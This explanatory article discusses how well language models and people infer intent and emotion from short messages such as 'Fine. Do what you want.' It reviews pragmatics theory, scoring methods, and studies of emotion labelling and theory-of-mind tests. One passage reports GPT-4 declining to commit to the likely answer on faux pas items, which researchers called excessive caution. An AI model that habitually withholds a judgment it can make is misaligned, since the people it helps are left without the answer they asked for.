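# How reliably language models infer a person's intent from short descriptions without context

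## What does it mean to infer a person's intent from a short description?

Suppose a person gets a text message that reads "Fine. Do what you want." and asks a chatbot what the sender meant. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to produce plausible continuations of whatever a user types. To answer, it has to infer intent, which means working out what someone was trying to do or convey from a few words and often nothing else. How far the person should trust the reply depends partly on the model and partly on whether the five words in the message contain enough information to answer the question.

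According to ABC News' *AI chatbots hit the dating scene, becoming the lovelorn's modern-day Cyrano* (2026), an Associated Press report, people who use AI in dating most often have a chatbot draft messages to potential matches and interpret the replies. In *What happens when ChatGPT knows your dating life better than your friends?*, the relationship therapist Grayfner (2026) cites a survey attributed to The Harris Poll in which about one in five singles had used AI for dating tasks. That figure includes both writing replies and guessing whether the other person is interested, so the share who ask what a message meant must be smaller.

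Suppose the recipient had asked his partner whether he could spend the weekend away with friends. (The message and the couple are invented.) She may be annoyed and want him to notice and reconsider. She may not care either way and want to stop discussing it. Or she may sincerely agree and be telling him that the decision is his. People use these five words in all three ways.

### Intent, emotion and social meaning

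A person's *intent* is what they were trying to do or convey by an utterance or act, as distinct from its literal content and its effect. The British philosopher J. L. Austin drew a similar distinction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatics* (2006), he separated saying something from the act performed in saying it, such as promising or warning, and both from the consequences for the hearer's feelings and actions. For example, a woman who sends her partner the message "Do what you want" literally leaves a choice open, and in doing so she may be giving permission, protesting or closing the conversation. If her partner then feels guilty all weekend, that effect doesn't show that she intended it.

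The sender's emotion can mislead a reader about her intent. Suppose she was irritated that the user asked so late about a trip, but did want him to go. Her emotion is annoyance, and her intent is to give permission. A chatbot that answers "she's annoyed" identifies the emotion correctly but may well lead him to cancel a trip she wanted him to take.

*Social meaning* is what an utterance conveys about the speaker's attitude, standing or relationship to the hearer. It can differ from both of the others. The message may come across as cold even if she felt nothing in particular and put in two full stops out of habit. Austin stressed that what people do with words depends on the institutional and social setting, and the same five words from a manager to an employee might count as authorisation, even if the manager gave it grudgingly.

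### From what is said to what is meant

*Theory of mind* is the ability to attribute beliefs, intentions and feelings to others; researchers also use the term for tests of that ability. Psychologists call it a theory because nobody can observe another mind directly, so we have to infer what others think and feel from their behaviour. Children seem to learn early that other people want different things, and only later that others can hold false beliefs or hide their feelings. The man with the message needs nearly all of this, since he has to consider what his partner wanted, what she believed he wanted, and whether she tends to show displeasure or hide it. Although adults have this ability, the psychologists Boaz Keysar, Dale Barr and colleagues found that they often failed to use it when they interpreted a speaker's message.

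*Pragmatic inference* is the narrower skill of working out what a speaker means from what she says. If you invite someone to lunch and she replies that she has a one o'clock class she hasn't prepared for, you understand that she isn't coming, though she never said so. In the standard account, by the philosopher Paul Grice, hearers expect a speaker to be cooperative, which means truthful, relevant, clear and as informative as the occasion requires. When the literal content seems to fall short of that, they look for a further thought that would make the remark cooperative, which Grice called an implicature. On this view, an utterance is evidence about the speaker's meaning rather than a signal that the hearer simply decodes (Sperber and Wilson, 2005, *Pragmatics*).

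In the message, "Fine" already answers the question, and the sentence after it grants no further permission. Cooperative speakers don't add words without a reason, so a reader using this method would infer that the sender had one. She may have meant that the choice is *his* and not hers, which would suggest that she objects.

The same steps also lead to the opposite conclusion, that she agrees. "Fine" alone might have sounded grudging, and a cooperative speaker would want to remove the doubt, so she added a sentence to make clear that he is free to go. This is a known defect of the theory. The entry on implicature in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the reasoning theorists use to derive real implicatures usually works equally well for ones that nobody intends. The derivations of real implicatures look convincing because the reader already knows the conclusion. For example,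 "Some athletes smoke" normally conveys that not all do. By the same reasoning, it should also convey that not even several do, but it doesn't.

A fluent explanation of why she must be annoyed is therefore weak evidence that she is. In Sperber and Wilson's theory, hearers follow the path of least effort and stop at the first interpretation that meets their expectations of relevance. A man who already feels bad about the weekend presumably stops at the interpretation that she is annoyed.

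### What the pasted message leaves out

*Context* here means anything that affects the meaning of a text but is not in its words. The pasted text lacks four kinds of context.

Tone is the most obvious thing that writing leaves out. If a speaker laughs as she says "Fine, do what you want", she is giving in amicably, but if she says it flatly while turning away, she is complaining. Punctuation and the occasional emoji are poor substitutes for her voice and face.

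The couple's history also affects how likely it is that she is annoyed. Suppose she has texted him "Fine." forty times this year and meant plain agreement in thirty-eight of them (invented figures). Annoyance now looks much less likely to him than it would to a stranger. If they have quarrelled about his weekends away since spring, it looks more likely again. If both are true, he has to weigh them against each other, which a chatbot without either fact cannot do.

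A speaker's situation includes the question she was answering and where she was at the time. Sperber and Wilson give the example of "It's midnight". An English listener who has just asked whether the pubs are open will take it to mean they are closed, which he ordinarily wouldn't. Similarly, "Fine. Do what you want." means little as a reply to "Thai or pizza?" but a lot as a reply to "I've decided to take the job abroad." A user who pastes only the message leaves out even this information about the situation.

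The other person's account is what the sender herself would say about the exchange. She might say that she had spent the day with a sick parent and had no attention to spare, and the best reading would then be that she was too tired to care about the weekend and meant no harm. The user can describe the tone, the history and the situation, but only as he sees them, so without her account the chatbot is still working from a *one-sided account*, a description of an encounter by only one of the people involved. Liesel Sharabi, a researcher at Arizona State University, says in Bustle's *Can AI Decode Your Situationship?* that the chatbot lacks the full relational context and has only what the user chooses to share.

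People often give a language model very little information from which to infer their intent. Jules White, who directs an initiative on generative AI at Vanderbilt University, complains in Global News' *AI chatbots are helping people communicate with dating partners* that many users supply "way too little" and then expect the chatbot to read their minds.

### Answers nobody has told the reader, and answers that do not exist

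A case is *underdetermined* when the available evidence fits several readings and doesn't show which is right. In *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) used this idea to choose social situations to put to chatbots. They kept a scenario only if the behaviour supported several plausible interpretations, nobody could directly verify the person's intention at the time, and the interpretations implied different next steps or a different view of the relationship. The pasted message meets all three criteria, since one reading implies that he should apologise and another that he should pack.

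The test does not distinguish between two conditions that call for different responses. In the first, there is an answer, but the reader doesn't know it. The sender was annoyed and knew it, and a phone call would probably settle the question. The encyclopedia's entry on implicature gives the example "I ate some of the cookies". A speaker can properly use that sentence to mean that she didn't eat them all, that she doesn't know whether she did, or, as a joking understatement, that she ate them all. She may mean exactly one of these while her hearer cannot tell which.

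In the other condition, there is no settled answer. Perhaps she resented the weekend and also wanted to be generous about it, and pressed send without deciding which she meant. Grice accepted that what a speaker implicates can be indeterminate, with an open-ended list of possible meanings. The philosopher Ernie Lepore and the computer scientist Matthew Stone describe some metaphors this way. A commentator who calls Iraq "Bush's Vietnam" may be inviting her audience to imagine a range of comparisons, so it would be a mistake to insist that she meant a single one. Yuan and colleagues draw on a related idea from communication research, that uncertainty between people is sometimes part of the interaction itself rather than a temporary gap.

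A sender can also be vague on purpose. People often imply things because it seems more polite than saying them outright, and a sender may want her message to pass for agreement while hinting at reluctance. In that case, she has a definite intent to leave the matter open, which none of the readings listed at the start describes.

More context helps when the person had a definite attitude. It may not help when her attitude was mixed, because a recording of her voice would only reveal a mixed tone, and a direct question might prompt her to make up her mind on the spot. This difference also affects how to check claims such as "she is probably annoyed" for calibration (whether stated confidence matches how often the claims are right), because some of them have no definite right answer.

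### Three standards for a correct reading

Measuring how often people or models infer intent correctly requires a way to score their answers. Psychologists who build tests of emotional intelligence have struggled with this for decades, and *What Is the Ability Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT) Good for?* calls it the hardest problem in the field. The methods in use are asking the writer, polling outside readers, and using the test author's answer key.

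A *first-party label* is the writer's own report of what she meant or felt. It seems the natural standard for intent, especially on Grice's view, which explains a speaker's meaning through her intentions (*Meaning and Communication*, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gathered such labels from 123 social media users, who uploaded their own posts and marked which of 27 emotions, or "neutral", each post expressed.

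But writers may misreport themselves. The posts in that collection could be up to a year old, long enough for users to misremember a mood, and users marked what a post expressed, which may differ from what they had felt. Designers of emotional intelligence tests tried scoring answers against a target person's own responses but dropped the method, partly because, according to *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2*, some targets respond idiosyncratically. If the man asks "Were you angry?" and his partner says "No, I said it was fine", she may be telling the truth, or she may be hiding her anger, as she may have done in the original message. And if she never settled what she meant, any definite intention she reports is partly invented.

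A *third-party label* is an outside reader's judgement, human or machine, of what the writer meant or felt. Researchers often use agreement among such readers to decide which answer is correct. *QEPro*, a paper on a French test for managers, describes the usual rule, which counts the most common response as correct. The original version of the MSCEIT, a widely used test of emotional intelligence, gave graded credit instead. If 81% of a panel of experts chose an answer, a test-taker who chose it scored 0.81.

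If 100 strangers read "Fine. Do what you want." and 62 call it annoyed, 20 indifferent and 18 sincere (invented numbers), the majority rule counts "annoyed" as correct, while graded credit gives "annoyed" 0.62 and "sincere" 0.18. But the readers know nothing about the sender, and if she was sincere, those who correctly answered "sincere" score lower under both rules than those who answered "annoyed". Simple averaging also treats all readers as equally knowledgeable, an assumption that *Inferential Emotion Tracking reveals impaired context-based emotion processing* criticises for tasks of this sort. A poll measures fairly well how the message comes across, so it suits social meaning better than intent.

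Outside readers can interpret a text very differently from the person who wrote it. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) compared participants' reports of their own emotions in staged customer-service conversations with the labels of three outside annotators. Agreement averaged about 0.21 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A model that matched the annotators perfectly would still have disagreed with the participants much of the time.

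Test authors can avoid the dispute by supplying an answer key. For the Eyes Test, which asks people to name a mental state from a picture of someone's eyes, the authors chose the target words first, then counted a word as correct if at least five of eight judges picked it. The Situational Test of Emotional Understanding takes its key from a theory of emotion, so its answers depend on the theory being right. Story writers have more freedom because they decide what their characters feel. A writer could put "Fine. Do what you want." into a scene, add a slammed door, and mark "annoyed" as correct. Such a key leaves out messages that come without a clue like the slammed door and, unless "cannot tell" is an option, senders who had not made up their minds.

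## How well do people and models recover what a writer meant or felt?

Researchers measure how often readers understand a writer correctly by collecting texts that the writers labeled themselves, then asking other people or language models to guess the labels. Most of these studies are about feelings, so a good score doesn't guarantee that a reader would also get the intent right. Studies of sarcasm come closer to testing intent, because a sarcastic writer means something other than what she literally writes.

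A model's score also means little without a human score beside it, and people turn out to be a fairly modest standard.

### People reading e-mails and texts

Writers overestimate how well readers understand them. *Egocentrism over e-mail* (Kruger, Epley and colleagues, 2005) reported five experiments in which people tended to believe they communicated over e-mail more effectively than they did. In the fifth, as Pollmann and Roos (2025) describe in *I get u*, participants e-mailed five jokes to another participant, rated how funny the jokes were and predicted how funny the receiver would find them. The senders strongly overestimated the receivers' amusement.

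Kruger and his co-authors attribute this to egocentrism, the difficulty of setting aside one's own perspective when judging someone else's. A person typing a sarcastic sentence "hears" the sarcasm and finds it hard to imagine a recipient who doesn't. The woman who wrote "Fine. Do what you want." presumably heard it in her own weary or warm voice, and might be surprised that her partner needed help interpreting it.

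Readers can be overconfident too. Riordan and Trichtinger (2016), in *Overconfidence at the Keyboard*, ran three experiments, with 50, 50 and 70 participants according to a summary by the Institute for Public Relations. In one, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *You're Joking*, participants wrote an e-mail to evoke a particular emotion, such as disappointment with a new restaurant, and sent it to both friends and strangers. The recipients rated the e-mail for eight basic emotions and said how sure they were.

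Friends were no more accurate than strangers, although writers expected friends to do better. Readers were very confident in their interpretations. The Association for Psychological Science reports that this confidence was unrelated to accuracy, while the abstract calls it only "somewhat unwarranted". Readers also tended to see more emotion in the messages than the writers had intended.

The result for friends is a little surprising, because knowing someone helps in other settings. Pollmann and Roos cite an experiment in which male friends were better than male strangers at guessing each other's thoughts and feelings from a videotaped conversation. Those friends could see and hear each other, so perhaps familiarity helps people interpret a voice or a face more than it helps them interpret text.

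The researchers added in a press release, published by Medical Xpress as *Friends are no better than strangers in accurately identifying emotion* (2016), that readers can tell that a writer is angry but not *how* angry. The degree of anger could be what matters to the man with the message. If his partner is mildly irritated, he can probably go away for the weekend and bring back a present, but if she is furious, that would be a bad plan.

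Readers did better in other experiments. In *Implicit communication of emotions via written text messages*, Holtgraves (2022) asked 68 students to write text messages that conveyed 22 emotions without naming them, and gave the messages to another 68 students. When readers had to name the emotion in their own words, they were right 20% of the time, though the scoring was strict enough that "mad" didn't count as correct for "anger". In a second experiment, readers chose from a list and were right 50% of the time, compared with about 5% expected from guessing.

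Readers' mistakes were also fairly small. When they chose the wrong emotion, it still matched the intended one in being pleasant or unpleasant 85% of the time in the first experiment and 91% in the second. Counting correct answers as well, readers got this right about 88% and 95% of the time. Holtgraves also found that readers' confidence was related to their success, while senders' confidence was not, which conflicts with the bleaker account of the e-mail experiments. It is therefore still unclear whether a reader's confidence helps predict their accuracy.

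These students had two advantages over a chatbot given only a pasted message. First, the writers were deliberately trying to convey an emotion. The sender of "Fine. Do what you want." may not have been trying to convey any, and the main question about her message is whether it was unpleasant at all. Second, in the first experiment at least, the readers knew the situation. Students reading a message meant to convey happiness were told to imagine that they had just landed their dream job and that the message came from a friend.

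### Real messages between people who know each other

Pollmann and Roos objected that much of this research used strangers, laboratory tasks or messages already identified as problematic. They asked people to find a real conversation in which they had invited a friend to do something, then had both sides rate the friend's reply from 1 (extremely negative) to 9 (extremely positive). In 171 pairs, senders rated what they had intended at 7.39 on average, and receivers rated the replies at 7.25. For 61 work and study e-mails, the averages were 6.92 and 7.07. Pollmann and Roos concluded that people correctly interpret the tone of everyday messages.

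The averages are evidence against the popular belief that people read texts more negatively than senders mean them, but they are weak evidence of whether individual readers understood the messages they received. In an invented example, one sender intends a 9 and her friend reads a 5, while another sender intends a 5 and her friend reads a 9. The intended and perceived ratings both average 7, even though both friends badly misread their messages.

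The correlation between senders' and readers' ratings, which shows how well individual readers did, was only 0.33 for texts and 0.38 for e-mails, where 1 would mean that the ratings rose and fell together perfectly. Based on the published spreads, a sender's rating of a text typically differed from her friend's by about 1.7 points. Guessing 7.4 every time without reading the messages would have given a typical error of 1.4.

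That comparison is somewhat unfair to the friends. Nearly all the replies were positive, so there was little variation to detect, and two people who understand each other well can still use a nine-point scale differently. Participants also rated the texts from memory, typically about a week after the conversation. Still, these correlations seem too small to support the claim that "people correctly interpret the tone".

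The sample probably contained few messages like the one in the example. Participants chose which conversation to submit and then had to ask the friend to fill in a survey about it, which people are unlikely to do during a quarrel. Pollmann and Roos quote a closer case from earlier research on texting, in which someone replied "K." and the recipient asked if they were mad. The sender said no and asked why, and the recipient's only evidence was the "K."

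### Sarcasm, and when readers ask for context

A reader who takes a sarcastic remark literally can get its meaning backwards. According to Li and colleagues, Silviu Oprea and Walid Magdy's *iSarcasm* (2019), which presents a dataset of intended sarcasm, compared sarcasm as writers labelled it with sarcasm as outside annotators perceived it. Annotators may miss sarcasm the writer intended, or hear it in a sincere remark. A model trained on their labels learns what sounds sarcastic to them, and will presumably repeat their mistakes.

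Readers sometimes notice that they need context to tell what a writer meant. Wallace, Choe and colleagues (2014), in *Humans Require Context to Infer Ironic Intent (so Computers Probably do, too)*, had three undergraduates judge whether each sentence in 3,020 Reddit comments was meant ironically. The labels came from the students rather than the commenters, so nobody knows how often the labels were right. But the labelling tool recorded when the students pressed a button to request the surrounding discussion or the linked web page.

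On average, the students asked for context on 30% of comments, though one did so for only 12% and another for 56%. They had to give an answer before seeing the context, and they often changed their minds afterwards. One student switched from "ironic" to "not ironic" 86 times. The odds that somebody asked for context were about four and a half times as high for comments that at least one student eventually judged ironic as for the other comments.

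One comment praised Senator Ted Cruz for a "great idea", and all three students wanted more context before deciding whether it was ironic. The commenter had posted it in a forum for conservatives, which suggested the praise was sincere. But the commenter's earlier posts repeatedly derided Cruz, so the students decided it was ironic. If they had looked only at the forum's name, the context would have made them more confident of the wrong answer. A man who tells a chatbot that his partner "always says fine" may be giving it similarly misleading context.

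Wallace and colleagues also trained a simple program to detect irony from counts of words and punctuation. It made more of its mistakes on comments for which the students had wanted context, which suggests that some comments are hard because their words don't show whether the author was being ironic. The program was far cruder than a modern language model, so its error rate matters little now, but a better model given the same words would still lack the author's comment history.

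### How to score a reader

Studies that compare readers with writers mostly use four measures: precision, recall, F1 and Cohen's kappa. Suppose the partner sends 100 short messages in a year and later reports that she was annoyed in 20 of them. A reader goes through all 100 and marks the ones he thinks were annoyed. (All these numbers are invented.)

| | She was annoyed | She wasn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
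| Reader says "annoyed" | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Reader says "not annoyed" | 8 | 62 | 70 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Suppose the writers of 20 messages were annoyed, and a reader labels 30 messages "annoyed", 12 of them correctly. His *precision*, the share of his claims that are right, is 12/30, or 0.40. His *recall*, the share of the annoyed messages that he found, is 12/20, or 0.60. For someone who asks a chatbot about one message and is told "she's annoyed", precision matters most, because he wants to know how often such a claim is true.

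A reader can raise his recall by saying "annoyed" more often, but this usually lowers his precision. *F1* combines the two as twice their product divided by their sum, here 2 × 0.40 × 0.60 / (0.40 + 0.60), or 0.48. When precision and recall differ, F1 is closer to the lower one. A reader who called every message annoyed would have perfect recall but a precision of 0.20, so his F1 would be only 0.33.

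*Cohen's kappa* corrects for the agreement expected by chance. The reader and the sender agree on 74 of the 100 messages (12 annoyed and 62 not). The sender was annoyed in 20% of the messages, and the reader labels 30% of them "annoyed". If he assigned his 30 labels at random, they would still agree on about 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 62% of the messages. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, so (0.74 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or about 0.32. A reader who never chose "annoyed" would agree with the sender on 80% of the messages but have a kappa of 0.

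Correcting for chance agreement can make a large difference in real data. The students who judged irony agreed with one another on 84% of sentences, but their kappa was only 0.34. These figures imply that they would have agreed on about 76% of sentences by chance, which is roughly the rate for two people who each call one sentence in seven ironic at random.

### Models and people on the same posts

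Li and colleagues asked people and models to label the 729 posts, and treated the labels chosen by the 123 authors as the correct answers. Authors and readers could choose several of the 28 categories for each post. Six people read each post, three who matched the author in age group, gender and race, and three who differed on at least two of these. Five models from 2023 and 2024 did the same task: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers compared the majority vote within each group of readers with the author's labels.

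They calculated precision, recall and F1 for each emotion, then averaged each metric across emotions (macro-averaging), so that a rare emotion such as grief counted as much as joy. They repeated the analysis after sorting the 28 categories into seven broad groups: joy, love, anger, surprise, fear, sadness and neutral.

| Readers | Precision, 28 categories | Recall | F1 | Precision, 7 groups | Recall | F1 |
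|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Similar people | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Dissimilar people | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.45 |

The models did better overall than both groups of people, almost entirely because they had higher recall, meaning they found more of the emotions that writers reported. When they said a post expressed a given emotion, they were right about as often as the human readers, a little under four times in ten on average. In this study, then, a judgment such as "she's annoyed" was roughly as reliable from a model as from a stranger. People similar to the writer matched or beat the models on grief, sadness and curiosity.

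Part of the models' lead may come from the voting. With three human readers, at least two had to tick the same emotion out of 28 before it counted, so when one chose "joy" and another "excitement", the vote could record neither. Models agreed with one another more than people did, and they lost fewer labels this way. When Li and colleagues scored human readers individually, average recall was 0.39 for similar people and 0.35 for dissimilar people. These averages are across posts rather than emotions, so they aren't strictly comparable with the table, but they suggest that single readers miss fewer emotions than the voting results indicate.

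The comparison also put people at a disadvantage. The researchers paid readers $2.00 to label five to ten posts in about ten minutes, which left about one to two minutes for each post and its 28 definitions. A friend who cared about the answer would surely spend longer. The model scores in the table come from a committee of five models, whereas a person who consults a chatbot usually gets one model's answer.

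The models also agreed with one another especially often about annoyance, joy and love. If the man asks a second chatbot about the message and gets the answer "annoyed" again, that is weaker confirmation than he might think, because two models can have the same bias.

One such habit, visible in the appendix, is that the models almost never label a post neutral. Writers marked 6.3% of their own posts, about 46, as neutral. Readers similar to the writer and readers dissimilar to the writer each marked just over 4%. The models' majority vote marked 0.1%, a single post. The instructions may have encouraged this, because they asked for a yes or no on each emotion in turn, and a model that considers 27 emotions will probably find one that fits. But a user who asks "what is she feeling?" also implies that there is a feeling to find. These models seem most likely to misread the sender who doesn't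 care either way about the weekend.

### What pulls the scores down

Some of the reasons for the low F1 of 0.40 have nothing to do with misunderstanding. One is that the 28 categories overlap. A reader who says "joy" when the author ticked "excitement" has understood the post well enough for most purposes, but the score counts one emotion missed and one wrongly named.

Scoring by the seven broad groups removes most of these near misses and raises the models' F1 to 0.54, though broader categories are also easier to get right by chance. The models' kappa, which corrects for chance, ranged from about 0.2 to 0.5 for the broad groups, depending on the emotion. Li and colleagues conclude that readers often chose emotions substantially different from the author's, and the results seem to support this.

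Only 44% of the posts were text alone. The rest combined text with images, which readers and models saw in screenshots. A photograph may make a mood obvious or may mean something only to the people in it. The headline scores pool both kinds of post, so they don't measure how well people or models would do on a five-word chat message.

Two of the researchers checked every post and flagged 9.2% of the writers' own labels as spurious, meaning that nothing in the post could reasonably justify them. Some participants may have clicked through the form without much thought. If the posts with spurious labels were impossible to get right, removing them would raise a score of 0.40 to about 0.44 on a rough calculation, so careless labelling can't explain most of the gap.

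Those labels weren't necessarily wrong, either. The researchers were outside readers themselves, and a label looks spurious to an outsider when the feeling doesn't show in the text, so they kept the flagged posts in the analysis. If the sender of "Fine. Do what you want." told a researcher that she had felt "love", a reviewer might well flag the label even though she could be telling the truth.

Readers and models did best when the author used plain emotional language, such as "happy" in a joyful post or "thank you" in a grateful one. They did badly when an author introduced a pet dove named Toki and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism. They also struggled with Reddit replies shown without the earlier conversation, and with posts that contained emotional words but that the author had labelled "neutral". "Fine. Do what you want." contains no plain emotional word, and the pasted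 version leaves out the question it answered.

Telling the models the author's age group, gender and race barely helped. F1 changed by a statistically detectable but tiny amount, and the median stayed at 0.40. Human readers who were similar to the author also did only slightly better than dissimilar ones (0.32 against 0.28). Demographic information is evidently a weak substitute for knowing the individual and their circumstances that day.

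### Guessing the writer's own word

A ready-made list of emotions makes writers describe their feelings in someone else's terms. In *Fluent but Unfeeling*, Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2025) avoided this with EXPRESS, a dataset of more than 33,000 Reddit posts in which people named their own feelings, in phrases like "I feel" or "I am" followed by an emotion word. They hid the emotion word in each post and asked models to fill it in. The dataset includes 251 different emotion words. In one post, the hidden word is "afraid". The writer has just won a part in a film, which might suggest "excited", but has no acting experience and is worried that the director will find out.

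Of fourteen models tested without examples to learn from, the best produced the writer's exact word for the emotion 32% of the time and the worst 5%. The best was RoBERTa, a small older model built to fill in blanks, and GPT-4o was just behind it at 31%. In Holtgraves's experiment, human readers who named emotions in their own words scored 20%, but their texts were much shorter and covered fewer emotions, so the human and model scores are not closely comparable.

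Requiring an exact match is a severe test, because it counts "angry" as wrong when the writer said "furious", even though the two words are close in meaning. Shu and colleagues therefore converted each word into a profile of whether people associate it with each of eight basic emotions, such as fear and trust, and with positive and negative feeling. "Angry" and "furious" have the same profile. Even so, GPT-4o matched the writer's full profile only 39% of the time. It usually got part of the profile right, with an average F1 of 0.71 across the ten entries, compared with 0.32 for random profiles.

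The models overused words like "anxious", "overwhelmed" and "frustrated" where writers had used a wider range. They also tended to choose milder words than the writers had, such as "angry" for "furious" and "afraid" for "terrified". Human readers of e-mail had trouble with intensity too, so models don't seem to be a good way to find out how angry someone is.

Shu and colleagues tried several ways to improve the models' guesses. Showing GPT-4o four similar posts with the answers filled in raised its exact matches from 31% to 36%. Asking it to think step by step made no real difference, and doing the same with the other models lowered most of their scores. Longer passages didn't help either. On a sample of 1,000 posts, GPT-4o scored 35% both when it saw about 350 words around the missing word and when it saw the full post, which averaged about 1,350 words.

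That last result is limited evidence that context doesn't matter, because 350 words is already a lot compared with a text message. The extra thousand words came from the same person telling the same story, so they couldn't supply a tone of voice or another person's account. The experiment doesn't show what a user who pastes five words would gain by adding the previous ten messages.

The researchers then took 213 posts on which GPT-4o and the writer clearly disagreed and showed both words to three emotion experts without saying which was which. By majority vote, the experts preferred the model's word in 97 cases and the writer's in 89. They found both equally good in 5 cases and reached no majority in the other 22. The experts also often disagreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.21 (using a version for more than two raters).

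In many cases the model probably did better than its scores suggest, because its "wrong" answers were reasonable descriptions of what the writer was going through. Experts liked the model's words for being specific and fitting textbook definitions of emotions, and the writers' words for fitting the story. But the writers had said what they felt, and experts who saw both answers side by side picked the writer's word less than half the time. If experts can't reliably tell a plausible reading from the true one, a worried person using a chatbot at home probably can't either.

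Models may do better on EXPRESS than they would on ordinary messages. A person who writes "I feel terrified" in a long post is being unusually open, and the rest of the post probably contains more clues than an ordinary message does. The posts date from 2009 to 2024, and some may have been in the models' training data, which would make the scores too high. The scores could also be too low, because people don't choose emotion words with great care, so a model can miss the word and still understand the feeling.

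### Newer models

The models in both studies are now old, and it is unclear whether anyone has repeated either test with a 2026 model. Newer models might well do better, since the larger versions beat the smaller ones in every family that Shu and colleagues tested. The exact matches of Meta's Llama 3.1, for instance, rose from 15% with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 26% with 70 billion. A stronger model could presumably also learn to say "neutral" more often. But even a very skilled model could not tell from five words whether the sender had spent the day with a sick parent, so scores on short messages should stop rising at some point, though nobody has measured where.

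The nearest 2026 result comes from a different kind of system, emotion-recognition models trained on observers' labels. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) tested these models on speakers' own reports of their emotions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the models scored about 0.3 for how pleasant or unpleasant the speakers felt and close to 0 for how calm or worked up they were.

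Agreement on pleasantness rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 when speakers talked about something that mattered to them. People may show more of what they feel on such subjects. Whether this holds for text messages is unknown, since someone who cares a great deal about a weekend can still type only "Fine" when describing it.

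## What do high scores on tests of social reasoning show?

Since 2023, language models have matched or beaten people on many tests of theory of mind and emotional intelligence. Their record at inferring the feelings that writers reported looks far worse. Much of the difference probably comes from how psychologists write the tests.

### How an item gets its answer

A typical test item has a short story (a vignette), a question about what a character knew, felt or meant, and an answer key. The item's writer makes sure the story contains the facts the key depends on.

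The faux pas test describes people who say something hurtful because they don't know or have forgotten a relevant fact. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo et al., 2024) reprints an item in which Jill has just bought and put up new curtains when her best friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will get new ones. The last question asks whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the answer scored as correct is "no".

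Readers have to infer what Lisa knew because the story doesn't state it. The main clue is that she says she hopes Jill will get new curtains, which would be odd if she knew Jill had just done so. Jill also shopped with her mother, so Lisa probably wasn't there.

Without those two clues, the story is only that Jill buys curtains and puts them up, and Lisa comes round and says, "Oh, those curtains are horrible." Lisa may not know the curtains are new, or she may know and be blunt or teasing. She might even have been in the shop and argued for a different pair. The answer in the key is still "no", but it no longer follows from the story.

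A careful test author would discard the shortened version, but people often ask chatbots about similar items, such as "Fine. Do what you want." pasted without the rest of the conversation.

Newer tests have the same design. *CogToM* (2026), a large set of theory-of-mind tasks for language models, includes seven tasks on intention. In one, two characters jointly cause a bad outcome and the model has to say what each intended. In another, the model has to judge whether a character's intention was as harmful as the result. Tasks like these need characters with definite intentions and a story that reveals those intentions.

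### GPT-4 and the curtains

In 2023, Strachan and his co-authors gave five tests to GPT-4, its predecessor GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B. Each model took each test 15 times in separate chats, and about 50 people took each test for comparison.

| Test | What it asks | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Where will someone look for an object that another person moved while he was out? | Level with people | Level | Level |
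| Irony | Did the speaker believe what she said? | Better than people | Worse | Worse |
| Hinting | What is an indirect remark asking for? | Better | Level | Worse |
| Strange stories | Why did a character say something untrue? | Better | Level | Worse |
| Faux pas | Did the speaker know the fact that made the remark hurtful? | Worse | Worse | Better |

Oddly, the weakest model did best on the faux pas test. GPT-4 recognised that Jill would feel hurt, but when asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, it tended to answer that the story didn't make this clear, which was marked wrong. It almost never said that Lisa did know.

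Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations for GPT-4's failures. It might be unable to infer what the speaker knew, it might come up with several possibilities but be unable to rank them, or it might rank them correctly but decline to commit to the likeliest. They then asked instead whether it was *more likely* that the speaker knew or didn't know, and GPT-4 answered every item correctly. They concluded that its failures came from excessive caution, possibly a side effect of training meant to stop it from making things up.

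The researchers noticed that a model could get a perfect score on this follow-up without understanding anything, just by always answering "didn't know". This works because the speaker in a faux pas story never knows what makes the remark offensive. So they wrote six new stories in three versions each. In one story, Michael, who was an awkward boy who wrote poetry at school, meets a former classmate, Amanda, at a reunion. In the faux pas version, she tells him about a super awkward guy who wrote poetry and says she hopes he isn't coming. In another version, she asks Michael if he still writes poetry, which implies that she remembers him. In the neutral version, she asks where the bar is.

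GPT-4's answers changed with the story, as people's did. LLaMA2 gave much the same answers whether Amanda asked about the poetry or the bar, and reported an offensive remark in every version, including the one about the bar. Its better-than-human score on the original test is therefore very weak evidence that it understood the stories.

The researchers' explanation of GPT-4's results seems right, but the model's original answer was also defensible. The story strongly suggests, but doesn't establish, that Lisa didn't know. Most people hear "Did Lisa know?" as a request for the likely answer, so "it's unclear" is unhelpful, though it isn't a misreading of Lisa's state of mind. Some human participants also disagreed with the answer key. Several argued that the speaker had simply forgotten, so nobody had said anything wrong. The researchers eventually counted only the question about the speaker's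 knowledge.

### Emotional intelligence tests

More recent models have done well on tests of emotional intelligence. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five such tests to six models in December 2024 and January 2025, among them ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1 and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times. The human scores used for comparison come from the tests' original validation studies.

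| Test | Source of the key | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing emotions in difficult situations (STEM) | Experts | 78% | 52% |
| Understanding which emotion a situation causes (STEU) | A theory of emotion | 78% | 60% |
| Recognising mixed emotions (GEMOK-Blends) | Typical signs of each emotion | 85% | 67% |
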